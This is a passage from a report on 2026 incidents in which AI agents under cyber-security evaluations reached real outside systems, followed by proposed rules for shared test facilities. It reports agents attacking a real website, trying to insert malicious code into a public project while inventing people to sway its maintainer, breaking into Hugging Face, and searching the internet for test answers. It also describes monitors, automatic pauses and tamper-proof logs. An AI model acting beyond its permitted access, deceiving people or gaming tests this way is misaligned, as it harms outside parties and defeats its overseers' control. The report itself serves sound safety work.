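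Models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says its model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company had believed nobody owned the name. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment.

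UK AISI, in contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

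The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Nobody had set up live monitoring for the test itself, so it was the institute's general security monitoring that raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff ended every run within about an hour. The institute now requires a reason for any internet access and is adding live monitoring.

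These organisations reported their own incidents, so the true number may be higher. The Record notes that Irregular did not say how many occurred in total.

### Rules for a safer run

As a first rule, someone who did not build the test should check the network settings before any run starts. That person should test the connections directly, because in the Irregular cases everyone relied on an incorrect description of the network. Anthropic now asks all organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do such a check before every evaluation. By default, there is no internet access and the only connection is to the model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

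If agents need tools, staff can copy them into the sealed network beforehand. A user who wants live internet access should have to explain why copies aren't enough. Closing the network also makes results more reliable, because models can't search the internet for answers to test questions. NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models doing this.

The same reviewer should check the task. Of the 898 tasks in the OpenAI evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. UK AISI also found that some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. Reviewers should therefore confirm that each task has a solution within the rules and that no fictional target shares its name with a real one. The prompt should tell the agent where it may not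 go. Anthropic recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that there is no access.

Tests need a sealed network even when the model has good instructions. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it identified its target as real, but an older one carried on. Anthropic later said that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

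Before each run, the facility should name the duty officer who has the power to stop the test (see the checklist for agencies). That officer shouldn't need permission from the user, the developer or a manager. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after the most serious alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A facility's software should instead pause the run at once and call the duty officer, who then decides whether to continue. For its internal tests, Anthropic has built a similar system that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

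An automatic pause could help because a response that takes an hour can come too late. The malicious code in Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour, roughly as long as UK AISI took to contain its own incident. A false alarm is cheap by comparison, since losing an entire GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy would cost about $168 at the median, and a paused run may be able to continue.

Automatic monitors will miss some problems. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved the system knowing what had happened, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. Someone other than the person who ordered the test should approve any restart, since OpenAI's tests resumed before the company understood the problem.

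Logs should cover the model's reasoning and actions and all network traffic, and the agent should not be able to change them. Software should screen every run, because samples miss rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of its 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. Logs can contain working attacks or details of an unreleased model, so they need the same protection as the model itself.

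Users and staff should have to report any contact with a real outside system, even if it seems to have done no damage. Warnings were slow in 2026. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. UK AISI raised its alarm on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI about its model's role until 3 August.

After an incident, a shared facility should warn anyone affected within 24 hours. On the same day, it should tell the developer and everyone else using the same test environment, since one bad setting at Irregular affected models from three competitors. It should publish a short notice within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and publish the total number of incidents each year.

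The facility should not automatically suspend a user when it stops a run. In most of the 2026 cases, the people running the environment had left the connection open, and a visiting university that followed their instructions would not have been at fault. The facility should suspend a user who changes approved network settings, turns off monitoring or hides an incident. If the facility is at fault, it should stop every test that uses the same settings until an outside reviewer has checked the repair.

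### Could small and foreign evaluators still take part?

Small organisations could not meet these rules on their own. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so someone would have to be on duty through at least one night. Round-the-clock cover takes about five people once holidays are included, which would cost $1.25 million a year at the salary assumed earlier. Five people would be most of a small nonprofit's staff but only about a tenth of the example facility's 48 specialists. The facility should provide the duty officers, reviewers and monitoring software, so that users only have to follow the rules.

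Clearances are harder to share. The table shows what each group could use if the facility kept its strictest requirements.

| Route | Small nonprofit | Foreign evaluator | What the route leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | Yes | Yes | Unreleased models and skills hidden by safeguards |
| Enclave or tests run by staff | Yes | Yes, if the developer and host government agree | Follow-up questions based on earlier answers |
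| Closed network | Yes, after vetting | Yes, after political approval | Tests based on classified information |
| Classified rooms | Only staff with clearances | Rarely, under an agreement between governments | Full publication of the findings |

Many evaluators would have little need for the classified rooms. On the open network, a Kenyan team could test a released model for fraud in Kiswahili, and a university could study deception in an open-weight model. Anthropic's new conditions for testers don't apply to models with their normal safeguards, so evaluators of its public products would face fewer requirements. But any agent with hacking tools should run in a sealed network, even if its model is public.

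Losing the closed network would matter much more. The nonprofit in the earlier biology example would have to let staff run its questions, and might miss a danger that appears only after several attempts. Foreign institutes would lose their chance to find problems in an unreleased model before it reached their citizens.

Excluding these groups would also do little to prevent a repeat of the 2026 incidents, which happened at a leading developer, a well-funded government institute and a specialist company that several developers trusted. A clearance would not have closed Irregular's open connection. Small groups have rarely had access to such models, though, so their safety record is mostly unknown.

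A new team could first run its test on an older open-weight model in the sealed network. Staff would see how the team worked and could correct bad settings before an unreleased model arrived.
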